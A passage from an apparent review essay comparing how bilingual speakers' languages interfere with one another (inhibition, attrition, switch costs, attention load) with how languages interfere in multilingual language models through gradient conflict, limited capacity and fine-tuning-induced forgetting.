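These are large effects compared with the average switch cost of 54 ms. On the same day, the standardised effect size (Cohen's d) was 2.08 for English and 0.87 for Dutch; psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. English slowed people more than Dutch at first, though error rates did not differ clearly between the two groups. By the end of the week, the two languages had about the same effect. The slowing was still significant overall, but the difference in errors (14% against 10%) was not. By then, ordinary forgetting had slowed people by around 600 ms on words they had not practised in another language, more than twice the slowing that practice added.

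Mickan and colleagues suggest that English does more harm than the participants' native Dutch because English words are harder to retrieve, which makes Spanish a stronger competitor. Dutch words, they suggest, are so easy to retrieve that a Spanish word learned the day before hardly interferes, so there is little to inhibit. To test this, they ran a second experiment in which 47 new participants practised either common or rare Dutch words. Rare words should behave like English, and they seemed to. Errors in Spanish rose from 2% to 8% after practice with rare words, but only from 4% to 6% after practice with common ones. However, the difference between the groups just missed significance (p = .057), and the difference in speed was even less clear (p = .106). As before, people slowed down more on words they had practised in Dutch (732 ms) than on the rest (210 ms).

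If this explanation is right, the first of the five tests needs some care. Speakers would inhibit a language according to its strength relative to the word they are trying to say, rather than its strength alone. A weak language could then be badly affected when people use another weak one.

Unlike Levy and colleagues, Mickan and colleagues used the same pictures for practice and for the final test. Someone who has just called a picture "candle" four times may think of "candle" again and have to get past it before finding the Spanish word. This interference, called blocking, could explain the whole effect. It could also explain why practicing English caused more forgetting than practicing Dutch, if practice strengthens English words more than Dutch ones, which have less room to improve. The experiments are good evidence that using one language can cause forgetting in another, but not that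 inhibition is the reason.

Other studies have also found that using words in one language can slow later recall of their equivalents in another. Bailey and Newman taught Welsh words to English speakers. The participants later produced the Welsh words more slowly if they had named the same things in English in between, but they made no more errors. In *Electrophysiological evidence for cross-language interference in foreign-language attrition*, Mickan and colleagues taught 27 Dutch speakers 70 Italian words over two days, then had them practise half of the words in English on the third. The participants recalled the practised half more slowly in Italian than the rest, and tended to recall them less completely.

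All of these words were new, and people might forget new words unusually easily. Mickan, Slesareva and colleagues (2024), in *New in, old out*, therefore tested English words that Dutch speakers had known for years. They picked 46 that each participant could already produce, taught them Spanish translations for half of these, and tested the English words again. People had more trouble with the English words whose Spanish translations they had just learned. The effect appeared immediately, so the new words did not need a night's sleep before they could interfere. According to Radboud University, where the team worked, people can prevent this by continuing to practise their English. The university describes the Spanish words as crowding out the English ones, which sounds more like blocking than inhibition.

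The same effect is harder to show outside the laboratory. Mickan, McQueen and colleagues (2023), in *Individual differences in foreign language attrition*, followed German students during a period of study in Spain and for six months after they went home, asking them every month how much they used each language. How much Spanish they forgot depended on how much and how well they kept using it. But speaking German or English also takes time away from speaking Spanish, so such a correlation cannot easily distinguish competition from lack of practice.

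### Living abroad

Immersion in a foreign country tests this over a much longer period. Linck, Kroll and Sunderman (2009) compared English-speaking students spending a semester in Spain with students learning Spanish in an American classroom. The students in Spain were better at Spanish but had more difficulty accessing English and listed fewer English words in a fluency test. Linck and colleagues took this to mean that the students were inhibiting English while they lived abroad. When the researchers retested some of these students about six months after they returned home, their English fluency had recovered.

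The students who went to Spain may have differed from the others before they left. Baus, Costa and Carreiras (2013) avoided this problem by testing the same people before and after immersion. They too found that access to the native language had declined, but only for rare words that did not resemble their translations. *Bilinguals implicitly name objects in both their languages* attributes this to disuse. Students abroad still say "bread" when they call their parents, but they may go months without saying "anvil". If they were suppressing the whole language, common words should be affected too, and in the 1994 experiment common words were affected most.

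Similarly, English speakers learning Chinese in Beijing produced fewer English words than people learning Spanish or French in a classroom, and they showed a larger advantage for common English words over rare ones.

However, disuse cannot be the only cause of such effects. The L2 after-effect can follow a few minutes of naming pictures, which is hardly long enough to get out of practice. *First Language Attrition*, a review of how people lose access to a native language, also cites signs of loss after short stays abroad and evidence that exposure to the second language plays a part. Inhibition or competition probably causes much of the immediate slowing, while disuse matters more over the following months.

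### Are related languages more vulnerable?

Languages do not have to be related for one to cause forgetting in the other. In an experiment by Isurin and McDonald (2001), English speakers learned a list of Russian words and then the Hebrew translations of some of them. They were worse at recalling the Russian words that they had also learned in Hebrew, although Russian and Hebrew belong to different families and use different scripts. Relatedness also does not easily explain why English caused more forgetting of newly learned Spanish than Dutch did, since English and Dutch are both Germanic languages. English has borrowed far more words from French and Latin, but that experiment excluded words that looked like their Spanish translations.

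Shared vocabulary seems to protect people from forgetting. In their 2019 review, Mickan and colleagues note that people forget cognates less than other words, and the native words that Baus and colleagues found to be vulnerable were not cognates. This fits almost any theory, because speakers have little reason to suppress one word in order to say another with the same meaning and nearly the same sound, and saying one is almost practice for the other. Similarity also seems to protect memory within a single language. In an experiment that Hulbert and Anderson describe, people who looked for similarities between the competing items had less retrieval-induced forgetting than people who focused on what was distinctive about each.

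Overlap in sound is less helpful when the meanings differ, as with English "shovel" and Russian "sharik" (balloon). *Parallel activation of multiple languages in trilinguals* tracked the eye movements of people who knew Russian, Hebrew and English. While listening to Russian, they were more likely to look at an object whose name sounded similar in another language if they knew that language well. When the screen showed one such object for English and another for Hebrew, proficiency had this effect for English but not for Hebrew. An object's influence therefore depended both on how well people knew the language and on what else was competing for their attention. The study measured brief distraction rather than forgetting, and the distraction may have no lasting effect.

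Some translations overlap only partly in form, such as English "table" and Dutch "tafel". The similarity could make one word easier to remember when you know the other, but it could also make the two easier to mix up. Mickan and colleagues did not know which effect would be stronger, and suggested comparing such pairs with translations that have nothing in common. Related languages have many partly overlapping pairs, so this comparison would be a good test of the hypothesis about them.

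One result gives the hypothesis some support. *Lexical Associations in a Native and Non-Native Language Affect Retrieval-Induced Forgetting* assumes that recalling a word can impair memory for other words only if they are connected to it, and that these connections are weaker in a second language. Practice improved memory in both languages, but it caused statistically significant forgetting of related words only in the native one. Closely related languages might likewise have more connections through which forgetting could spread. However, finding a significant effect in only one language does not show that the two effects differ, and the study examined links within a language rather than between languages.

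The second of the five tests therefore has no good answer yet for people, and the existing evidence on vocabulary leans against the hypothesis. Relatedness in grammar or script could work differently, but nearly all of these experiments tested single words. The Beijing study included a language very unlike English, but it does not help much here because the people learning Chinese were also the only ones living abroad.

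### Is anything really lost?

Most of the forgetting in these experiments is slower access. Mickan and colleagues measured Spanish naming times only for words that people eventually got right, so the slowing cannot mean that those words were lost. Even when people got a word wrong, they often remembered part of it. About two-thirds of the wrong answers in the first experiment, and 83% in the second, were partly correct, such as "embuda" for "embudo" (funnel).

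The effects also seem to fade, though researchers can't track them for long under controlled conditions. A week after the first session, the extra slowing after practice in English had shrunk from 672 to 271 ms. This could be recovery, but Mickan and colleagues point out in their review that everyday use of Dutch and English after the experiment interferes equally with all the Spanish words. The gap may therefore shrink because the words not practiced in English also become harder to recall. In this experiment, both sets did get slower over the week.

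Over years, people lose much more, and psychologists call this gradual loss of a language attrition when the person is healthy. Bahrick studied people who had learned Spanish at school and found that they did most of their forgetting in the first three to six years, after which the loss levelled off and the most basic words survived. The people who had known Spanish best lost the least. If attrition came mainly from inhibiting strong competitors, we would expect them to have lost the most. The finding fits better with weak knowledge fading or becoming harder to reach.

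Even then, much of the language remains. Some studies that tested only word recognition found almost no attrition after years without practice, whereas people can struggle to produce words within a year. People also relearn old words quickly, but this is weaker evidence that the words remain, since even a surviving fragment of a word would speed up relearning.

Many researchers go further and define attrition in adults as a problem of access. *First Language Lexical Attrition in a First Language Setting* defines it as non-permanent, and *New Structural Patterns in Moribund Grammar* quotes a definition in which it mainly affects retrieval, processing and speed, without damaging an adult's knowledge of the grammar. These definitions may well fit most cases, but they cannot be evidence that adults never lose anything permanently.

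How much people lose depends on more than practice and competition. *First Language Attrition* reports that among German Jews who fled to English-speaking countries before the Second World War, the strongest predictor of how badly their German declined was how negatively they felt about the language. Perhaps they avoided speaking German or even thinking in it, but this finding doesn't show whether they were inhibiting it in Green's sense.

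Real loss is most likely in people who stopped hearing their native language as children. Pallier and colleagues (2003) studied adults born in Korea who had been adopted by French families between the ages of three and eight. These adults could not pick out Korean sentences from sentences in other languages, and brain scans showed no special response to Korean. But Choi and colleagues (2017) found that Korean adoptees in the Netherlands, after some training in Korean speech sounds, learned to pronounce them better than Dutch people who had never been exposed to the language.

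## Does controlling two languages use up a shared mental resource?

The losses described so far affect particular words or one language as a whole. Controlling two languages could also interfere with mental tasks more generally. If suppressing Chinese takes effort, and people have a limited supply of it, a Chinese speaker using English might have less left for listening, remembering or planning.

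This idea combines three claims: that people control their languages with the same mechanism they use to resist other distractions, that this mechanism has a limited capacity, and that using it on one language leaves less for everything else. The first claim could be true without the other two, since a shared mechanism could have capacity to spare. Even if all three are true, they give no reason to expect related languages to suffer most. A speaker who is short of attention should do worse in any other language, related or not, and also at tasks such as mental arithmetic.

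### Is the mechanism shared?

Researchers usually test this by checking whether people who are good at ignoring distractions also differ in how they switch languages. In the Simon task, people press a left-hand key for a red square and a right-hand key for a blue one, ignoring where the square appears on the screen. In *Language Dominance and Sociolinguistic Experience Are Related to Language Control*, 89 Uyghur–Chinese bilinguals took 678 ms when the square was on the same side as the correct key and 712 ms when it was on the opposite side. This 34 ms difference is called the Simon effect, and a small one is supposed to indicate good inhibition. But the size of the effect was unrelated to how much switching into Uyghur slowed people down (r = .00) and barely related to the slowdown when switching into Chinese (r = .13, not significant).

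People who named pictures faster overall also tended to be faster in the Simon task (r = .32). The researchers attribute this to a shared ability to monitor for conflict, but some people may simply be faster than others at any task.

The missing correlation with switch costs is not strong evidence against a shared mechanism either. The two switch costs hardly correlated with each other (r = .17), although they came from the same people doing the same task. Differences in language dominance may explain part of this, because dominance affected the two costs in opposite directions. Each person also had only 20 switch trials per language, which makes the costs noisy and weakens their correlations with each other and with other measures.

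Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Cognitive Control on the Subcomponents of Language Control*, tested 62 Chinese–English bilinguals and again found that the Simon effect did not predict switch costs in either language. It did predict how much people slowed down in English when they had to mix the two languages, but only in speech, not in writing. Surprisingly, people with better inhibition slowed down more. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that these people were applying stronger control. But if they had slowed down less, that could have been explained as more efficient control. In addition, the link appeared in English, the weaker language, whereas Green's model implies it should appear mainly in Chinese.

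There may also be no general inhibition for language control to share. *Voir La Vie Sans Rose-Colored Glasses* (Paap and Majoubi, 2025) describes a study in which Rey-Mermet and colleagues used eleven inhibition tasks and concluded that each mostly measures how well people deal with its own kind of interference. Miyake and colleagues had earlier found a common factor behind three such tasks, so the question is not settled. But if the Simon task has little in common even with other non-verbal tasks, its failure to predict language switching is weak evidence about bilinguals in particular.

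In *Is adaptation involved in bilingual language production?*, Spinelli and Sulpizio (2024) varied how often conflict arose instead of comparing people with each other. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. Paap and Majoubi report that this slowing was 97 ms when most words matched their ink and 63 ms when most did not, presumably because people paid more attention when they expected conflict. Italian speakers also named pictures in English. They were faster at cognates such as "telephone" (Italian "telefono") than at words such as "house" (Italian "casa"), where the Italian name should compete more. This gap was about 87 ms whether cognates were common or rare in the list. So expecting conflict made people better at the Stroop task but not at keeping out Italian. However, cognates may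 be faster simply because the similar sound helps. The gap would then not measure competition, and better control would not be expected to shrink it.

Brain imaging, including the Polish naming experiment described at the start, gives more support to a shared mechanism. *Whole-Language and Item-Specific Inhibition in Bilingual Language Switching* (Zhu and Sowman, 2020) reviews studies of the pre-supplementary motor area, a region involved in controlling actions. Many found it active during language switching, but the results differ on which switches activate it. In one study it responded only to switches into the first language, in another only to switches into a later one, and in a third to all switches. Activity doesn't show that a region is necessary, so Zhu and Sowman disrupted this one with magnetic pulses while Mandarin–English bilinguals named pictures. This affected speech in general,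 but the evidence for a specific role in inhibiting a language was inconclusive.

The design of these experiments almost guarantees some overlap between language control and general attention. Participants have to remember what a red frame means, watch for it and follow the instruction, which would take general attention even if keeping two languages apart did not. In *No evidence that selection is resource-demanding in conflict and bilingual language production*, Spinelli and Sulpizio (2025) make a similar point about studies that compare language switching with switching between other tasks. Those studies mostly find similar patterns in both, but a cued switch involves general control regardless of how people keep their languages apart.

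### Does practice at controlling languages carry over?

If speaking two languages constantly exercised a general control mechanism, bilinguals might become better at tasks such as the Simon task. Psychologists have long debated whether this "bilingual advantage" exists, and the evidence in adults is now mostly against it. *Multilingualism, multicultural experience, cognition, and creativity* (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which a very small advantage disappeared after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. It also cites a study of more than 10,000 people who took 12 tests. The differences between bilinguals and monolinguals were negligible, and they disappeared once researchers accounted for factors such as age and education.

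Results for children are less consistent. According to *Associations Between Second-Language Proficiency and Executive Functions in Autistic and Neurotypical Children* (2026), a small advantage remained after the correction in one meta-analysis of 143 studies but became negligible in another of 149.

Leivada (2023) defends the advantage in *A Classification Bias and an Exclusion Bias Jointly Overinflated the Estimation*, arguing that critics exaggerated the publication bias by leaving out work such as doctoral dissertations and by counting null results together with negative ones. Grundy, another defender, found that significant results favouring bilinguals far outnumber those favouring monolinguals, even in unpublished work. Paap and Majoubi reply that students writing a thesis also have reasons to look harder for the expected result.

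Ellen Bialystok, the best-known defender of the view that bilingualism makes attention more efficient, argues that the benefit appears only when a task is hard enough. Some evidence supports this, but Paap and Majoubi point to five studies of a demanding memory task in which monolinguals did better on average. If Bialystok is right, controlling two languages improves attention in the long term. It could still use up a mental resource in the moment, much as exercise tires people before it makes them fitter.

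The lack of a clear bilingual advantage does not settle whether language control uses a shared mental resource. According to Paap and Majoubi, an advantage would require that language control routinely uses a general mechanism, that the mechanism grows stronger with use, and that the test depends on the same mechanism. A null result does not show which of these conditions is false. People may use general control to speak two languages without that control improving.

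Paap and Majoubi favour another explanation, that language control becomes automatic. A beginner may need general attention to keep the first language out, whereas a fluent speaker has a specialised routine for it, as an experienced driver does for changing gear. If so, whether language control uses a shared mechanism depends on how well someone speaks the second language, and studies of fluent bilinguals would be unlikely to detect one.

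### What happens when people have something else to do?

A more direct way to look for a limited resource is to give people a second task and see what they do worse. De Bruin and McGarrigle (2023), in *Dual-tasking while using two languages*, had 40 Mandarin–English bilinguals name pictures while also judging whether a tone was high or low. In one session a flag showed which language to use, and in the other they could choose. People took about half a second to judge a tone on its own and about a second longer when they were also naming pictures.

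People judged the tone 50 ms more slowly when a flag told them to switch languages and 62 ms more slowly when they chose to switch. Overall, they were about 100 ms slower in the session with flags than in the one with a free choice, and they rated the session with flags as more work (55 versus 45 out of 100).

De Bruin and McGarrigle assume that both tasks draw on a finite pool of attention, so harder naming leaves less for the tones. But people might instead have done the tasks one after the other. The tone came 300 ms after the picture, and on average people started naming the picture more than half a second before they answered the tone. A language switch delayed naming by about 40 ms, and this alone could have delayed most of the tone responses by a similar amount. Such a queue is also a limit, but it does not require a shared pool that language control uses up. Ten participants sometimes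 answered the tone first, and even then they were faster when they could choose the language (893 ms against 987 ms). This suggests that a queue does not fully explain the difference between the two sessions.

Slower responses to a tone also don't show that keeping a language out becomes harder. Spinelli and Sulpizio tested this in 2025 with 48 Italian–English bilinguals, who named pictures in English while letters appeared between the pictures. In the easy version, people pressed a key whenever they saw one particular letter. In the hard version, they pressed it whenever a letter matched the one two letters earlier, so they had to keep updating their memory. If holding back Italian uses the same limited resource as this updating, the hard version should have slowed naming more for non-cognates than for cognates.

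The extra load slowed both by about 100 ms. The gap between them was 100 ms in the easy version and 95 ms in the hard one, and the data were about 25 times more likely if the load had no effect on the gap than if it had one. Load did not change the Stroop effect either (75 ms and 72 ms), which is hard to reconcile with the idea of limited capacity even outside language. However, participants caught only 54% of the matching letters while naming pictures in the hard version, compared with 98% of the targets in the easy one. Some may have neglected the letters to keep up their naming performance, which would have made the load lighter than intended.

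This experiment used only one language at a time, but *Differential adaptation of bilingual language control to cognitive load* (2026) examined switching. Its 78 participants were Mandarin speakers who had started learning English at about age seven. They named pictures in Chinese only, in English only, in whichever language a coloured frame indicated, and in whichever language came to mind faster. They did each task once without distraction and once while listening for a target tone. In the listening condition, a tone sounded before a random half of the pictures, and participants pressed a key when they heard the target, which was half of the tones. The table shows average naming times in milliseconds.

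| Block | Chinese, no tones → tones | English, no tones → tones | Chinese compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 783 → 807 | 826 → 898 | 43 faster → 91 faster |
| Cued switching | 988 → 1,088 | 870 → 929 | 118 slower → 159 slower |
| Free choice | 777 → 815 | 732 → 752 | 45 slower → 63 slower |

With the tones, Chinese fell further behind English during cued switching. If the tones had used up what people needed to suppress Chinese, it should have recovered some of its advantage. Switch costs hardly changed, rising from 102 to 112 ms for Chinese and from 87 to 98 ms for English. The researchers conclude that load does not simply weaken control. They suggest that people under load can no longer judge precisely how much to suppress Chinese, so they suppress it too much.

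It is plausible that controlling two languages uses up a shared mental resource, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The main analysis compared cued switching with the single-language blocks. Relative to English, Chinese slowed by an average of 161 ms between those blocks without tones and 250 ms with them. More than half of the extra 89 ms comes from the single-language blocks, where the tones slowed English much more than Chinese. This seems to be because English was the weaker language, which has no obvious connection to suppression. When the researchers analysed cued switching separately, the load from the tones did not affect the size of Chinese's disadvantage. They had also predicted that load could make the reversal either larger or smaller, depending on which kind of control people used, so either result would have fitted their general view that control adapts.

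In the free-choice blocks, people also named pictures more slowly in Chinese than in English, but not because they were suppressing Chinese. Their Chinese was about as fast as when they used only that language. English had become faster, apparently because people switched to Chinese whenever an English word was slow to come, which removed the slowest English responses from the average. Reversed language dominance can therefore appear without inhibition of the dominant language, at least when speakers can choose which language to use.

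People were also slower and less accurate at detecting the target tone when they had to switch languages, especially on cue. This agrees with de Bruin and McGarrigle. Here the tone came before the picture, so people could not have been waiting to finish naming the picture, but they may still have been preparing for the next cue. The experiment had no matching task without language, so it cannot show whether switching between languages is more demanding than switching between, say, colours and shapes.

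The data best support a modest form of the last of the three claims, that switching languages on cue slows people down on another task they are doing at the same time. This slowing implies some limit, but it may be a limit on doing two things at once. Nobody has shown that inhibition itself runs short, and the best direct test found that it did not. It is still unknown whether bilinguals hold back a language with the same mechanism they use in the Simon task, and the correlations give little reason to think they do.

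### Running out of attention and running out of room

A shortage of attention is also different from a shortage of storage. Someone listening for a tone takes longer to say "chair" but does not forget the word, and should return to normal speed once the tones stop. If memory could hold only a limited number of words, learning a new one could push out an old one, which would still be missing after the lesson. Remembering the last two letters does use storage, but only for a few seconds. None of these experiments tested whether using one language leaves less permanent storage for another.

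This is why the fifth test requires more than a small model that loses its German. A closer parallel to a bilingual listening for a tone would be a model that drifts out of German more often when the prompt also includes a difficult problem, and returns to German when the problem is removed.

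## How do languages interfere with one another inside a model?

Training a model on one language can harm another even when the model has enough capacity for both. Because the languages share weights, a change that improves the model's English also alters its German. Whether its German gets better or worse depends on how much the two languages benefit from the same changes.

### What one training step does to another language

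A model's loss on a text is its average surprisal there, so a lower loss means better predictions. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training on language A therefore moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η × g_A

Here θ is the full list of weights, g_A is the gradient of A's loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. If the step is short, its effect on language B is roughly the change in each weight times the slope of B's loss for that weight, added up over all the weights:

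change in B's loss ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. Training on A also improves the model's predictions in B if the total is positive, and worsens them if it is negative.

Some unlearning methods raise the loss on the text the model should forget. The step is then +η × g_A, and its effect on B also changes sign, so the model gets worse in the languages where training on A would have helped.

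Suppose a model has only two weights, a learning rate of 0.01, and the following gradients. The numbers are invented. Portuguese serves as a close relative of Spanish, and Thai as a distant language.

| Language | Gradient | Dot product with Spanish | Change in loss after training on Spanish | Change in loss after suppressing Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | (3, 4) | 9 + 16 = 25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
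| Portuguese | (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | −0.24 | +0.24 |
| Thai | (−4, 2) | −12 + 8 = −4 | +0.04 | −0.04 |

Suppressing Spanish in this model damages Portuguese almost as much as Spanish, and slightly improves Thai. The damage to Portuguese comes from its overlap with Spanish, which would also have let it benefit from Spanish text. The model has no mechanism that inhibits Portuguese as a competitor, the way Green's schemas inhibit a speaker's other language. A model could therefore pass the second of the five tests, which checks whether closer languages are harmed more, without any inhibition.

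The formula still applies to refusal training, which usually keeps the original sign because it lowers a loss that measures how far the model is from refusing. The Llama model described at the start learned to refuse in Slovak from English examples, which suggests that the gradients for refusing in the two languages overlap. If the gradient for answering a harmless Slovak question in Slovak conflicts with the one for refusing in English, the same training steps could make the model refuse correctly and also make it answer in the wrong language.

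The formula is only an approximation, and it can fail badly for a finished model. Such a model may already have learned German about as well as it can, in which case its average gradient on German text is close to zero and the formula predicts almost no change. The next term in the expansion then matters more:

½ × η² × (g_A · H_B g_A)

H_B describes how the slope of B's loss changes as the weights move. At a minimum of the German loss, the surface curves upward or stays flat in every direction, so this term can only raise the loss or leave it unchanged. This is true whether the English step teaches something or suppresses it, so this kind of forgetting can happen even when the languages don't conflict.

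Fine-tuning also takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. Most training algorithms rescale the step separately for each weight, so the weights do not move exactly along the gradient. And the loss is an average over a lot of text, so a model could become much less likely to answer in German while its loss on German text hardly changes.

### Gradients in real models

Researchers call a negative dot product a gradient conflict. To compare languages, they usually divide the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives a similarity between −1 and 1. In the invented example, Spanish has a similarity of 0.96 with Portuguese and −0.18 with Thai.

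In *Gradient Vaccine*, Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) measured these similarities in models that translated between English and 25 other languages. Every 1,000 training steps, they computed the gradients on the same 3,000 sentences in every language, so differences in content could not affect the comparison. Languages from the same family had more similar gradients. The Slavic languages formed their own cluster, although some use the Latin alphabet and others Cyrillic. The researchers also trained models to translate from English into French and one other language. The more similar the two languages' gradients were, the better the French translations.

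The similarities changed during training. In one part of the network, the gradients for French and Hindi agreed at first and later conflicted, while in another part they did the opposite. A single measurement at the start would therefore poorly predict the final damage.

If conflict causes harm, removing it should help. One method subtracts from A's gradient the part that points against B's:

g_A′ = g_A − ((g_A · g_B) / |g_B|²) × g_B

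In the invented example, this changes the Spanish gradient from (3, 4) to (2.2, 4.4). A step along it leaves Thai unaffected and still lowers the Spanish loss by 0.242, compared with 0.25 before. Real models gained less from this than the example suggests. Wang and colleagues scored translations from English by their overlap with human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that translated only into French scored 41.8, while one that shared its weights among French, Czech, Hindi and Turkish scored 37.2 in French. Removing conflicts raised the French score to 37.7, and one version of their own method, which also adjusts gradients that agree too little, raised it to 38.8. Most of the drop from 41.8 remained, so either these methods missed much of the conflict or something else also lowered the French score.

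The same experiment shows that the first of the five tests can mislead. French and Czech, which had plenty of training text, each lost about 4.5 points by sharing a model, while Hindi and Turkish, which had little, gained 8 and 9 points. An inhibition account would also predict that strong languages lose and weak ones gain, but nothing had suppressed French or Czech. They had less to gain from the other languages' text.

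### Competition for room

A shortage of capacity could also limit how well a model learns a language. Some of what a model learns is useful in many languages, but a Czech noun ending is of little use in Hindi. A model with a fixed number of weights can store a limited amount, so at some point each new language may leave less room for the rest. Conneau and colleagues called this the curse of multilinguality in 2020. In their experiments, adding languages at first helped those with little text, but eventually performance fell.

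Limited capacity and gradient conflict are different problems. When gradients conflict, a training step that helps one language hurts the other, but later steps may still find weights that suit both. If the model is too small, no such weights exist.

*On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov, 2020) compares small models trained on a single language with models trained on that language plus English, using tasks such as finding names in a text. Adding English lowered the average score on this task from 86.9 to 84.7. Among the languages with little text, Telugu fell from 82.1 to 76.2, though Swahili improved slightly. English did worse when it shared a model with Russian (75.8) than with French (78.6), and cutting the French or Russian text to 100,000 sentences made hardly any difference to English. Early in training, English gradients conflicted with those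 of both French and Arabic, and more strongly with Arabic.

This suggests that distant languages interfere more, but adding Marathi, a close relative of Hindi, to a model of English and Hindi did not improve the model's Hindi on the same task.

They then gave each language its own copy of some of the layers. The average score rose to 86.5, almost as high as in the single-language models. But training in one language now helped much less with the others. When the researchers trained the models to find names using only English examples and tested them in the other languages, the average score was 57.4 with shared layers and 13.8 with separate ones. Separating languages would presumably also stop suppression from spreading between them. But a model trained to refuse harmful questions in English could then still answer them in Slovak.

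### Is it script or family that matters?

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how much 38 languages help or harm one another, as part of a project with 774 training runs. They trained models on two languages in equal parts and counted the tokens each model needed to predict the target language as well as a model that had read 42 billion tokens of that language alone. With n as the number of tokens in billions, the score is:

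transfer score = (84 − n) / 42

A model that splits its training equally between two languages has to train on 84 billion tokens to get 42 billion in the target language, so a score of zero means the other language made no difference. If the model needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5. The researchers measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the others from related measurements.

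Pairs of languages with the same script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Belonging to the same family also helped, but less. Shared tokens are a likely reason script matters, since a model can reuse what it has learned about a piece of a Spanish word when the same piece appears in Portuguese. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, including many not closely related to it.

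Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, covered more languages with much smaller models. They trained a two-layer network on each of 83 languages and on every possible pair, and scored the effect of language B on language A as follows:

interference score = (A's loss alone − A's loss with B) / A's loss alone

For example, if the loss on Welsh is 4.0 when a model trains on Welsh alone and 4.4 when it also trains on a second language, the score is −0.1. Every score in the matrix was negative except the one for Bosnian trained with Croatian, which showed a slight benefit. The negative scores may not show interference, because all the models trained for 10,000 steps. A bilingual model therefore apparently had about half as much training in each language, which alone could make most of the scores negative. *ATLAS* allows for this but the matrix does not, so the differences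 between pairs are more informative than the negative scores themselves.

Languages that shared a script interfered less with each other, but belonging to the same family gave no consistent advantage. Germanic and Semitic languages did well with almost any partner, while Celtic and Turkic languages did badly. The pattern also held in larger models with 24 layers. A model trained only on Greek identified what a user wanted in 45.8% of test sentences. Accuracy averaged 42.7% when the second language was Kurdish or Malagasy, and 40.2% when it was Tamil or Malayalam, which interfered more with Greek in the matrix. Malagasy is unrelated to Greek, so the smaller loss was not due to family.

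These results seem to contradict the family clusters in *Gradient Vaccine*. But the tasks differed, and script and family overlap so much that a few dozen languages may not be enough to separate their effects. Script currently has better support than family.

Both recent studies also found that interference is often one-sided. Welsh did little harm to other languages but was harmed considerably by them. In *ATLAS*, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much the second helped the first (r = −0.11), although close pairs such as French and Spanish were fairly even. The first-order formula cannot explain this asymmetry on its own, because g_A · g_B equals g_B · g_A. Possible reasons include poor-quality text in one language, or one language being harder to learn from the same amount of text. Unequal effects between languages can arise without inhibition, although psychologists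 have treated unequal switch costs as a sign of it.

All these models learned two languages together, and a shared script generally reduced the harm. If the derivation is right, suppressing one language would instead put languages with the same script most at risk. Unlearning experiments can test this prediction more directly.

### Larger models have less of a problem

Longpre and colleagues also estimated how the number of languages affects a model's loss:

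loss = E + P × K^0.11 / N^α + Q × K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens per language. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from their experiments. The first fraction is the loss from having too few weights, and the second is the loss from having too little text. Going from one language to 100 multiplies the first by about 1.66 and the second by about 0.83. So adding languages leaves less capacity for each one, but text in one language also helps the model learn the others.

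To learn four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model would need about 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less text per language. The estimate assumes that every language gets an equal share of the text, which is rarely true of commercial models, but it suggests that the curse of multilinguality is mild and that a moderately larger model can avoid it.

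Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found an even weaker curse of multilinguality. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them in English, and divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages. The English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. It rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, when they gave the rarest languages more than their natural share. The researchers attribute this rise to the poorer quality of text in those languages and the limited capacity of a model this size.

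When they introduced the languages in stages, the model got worse at the ones it already knew each time new ones were added, but it recovered as training continued on all of them. Forgetting after a change in the training text can therefore be temporary if the old languages stay in the mixture. Although Russian is itself Slavic, it was no better than English at supporting smaller Slavic languages until it took up more than half of the training text, which left little for the others.

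There may be no theoretical reason for a serious curse of multilinguality. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 therefore requires no more additional space than going from 10 to 100. The proof shows that enough space exists, but it does not show that training will use it well. In the paper's experiments, performance fell as languages were added, and the size of the drop depended on the data, computing power and evaluation method.

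Extra languages can even help in fine-tuning. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights on mathematics problems or on calling other software. Adding translations of the training examples into one other language improved the models' performance in English in 75% of comparisons, with a median gain of 3.4 percentage points in mathematics. Adding still more languages usually left performance in English and other well-resourced languages about the same. Each translation also gave the model more training, so the gains may not be due to language variety alone.

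Small models remain vulnerable, particularly in languages with little text. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (Paudel, Ginn and colleagues, 2026) compared small and large models from the same families in 13 languages. The small models' predictions tended to differ more from the large models' in languages with less text online. The weaker languages therefore fared worse, which is the reverse of the pattern needed to meet the first test. A comparison of model sizes cannot satisfy the fifth test either.

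### When fine-tuning on some languages damages others

Fine-tuning is riskier when the training data leaves some languages out. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues fine-tuned models on some translation directions and tested them on others. The models lost more of their ability in the untrained directions when there was more training text relative to their size. Most lost little with 117,000 sentence pairs, but all of them lost more with 54 million, and the smaller ones lost the most.

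To check that the quantity of text was responsible, they fine-tuned models on samples of different sizes from the larger collection. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, performance hardly changed. With 120,000, the models began to get worse at translating into languages missing from the fine-tuning, and with 1.2 million, the forgetting was severe. They also tried LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights and which many developers use because it needs fewer computing resources. It offered no clear protection against forgetting.

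The larger collection paired English with Javanese, Malay and Tagalog but left out Indonesian, a very close relative of Malay. Two models built specifically for translation almost completely lost the ability to translate into Indonesian. This looks like the harm to a related language that the hypothesis predicts.

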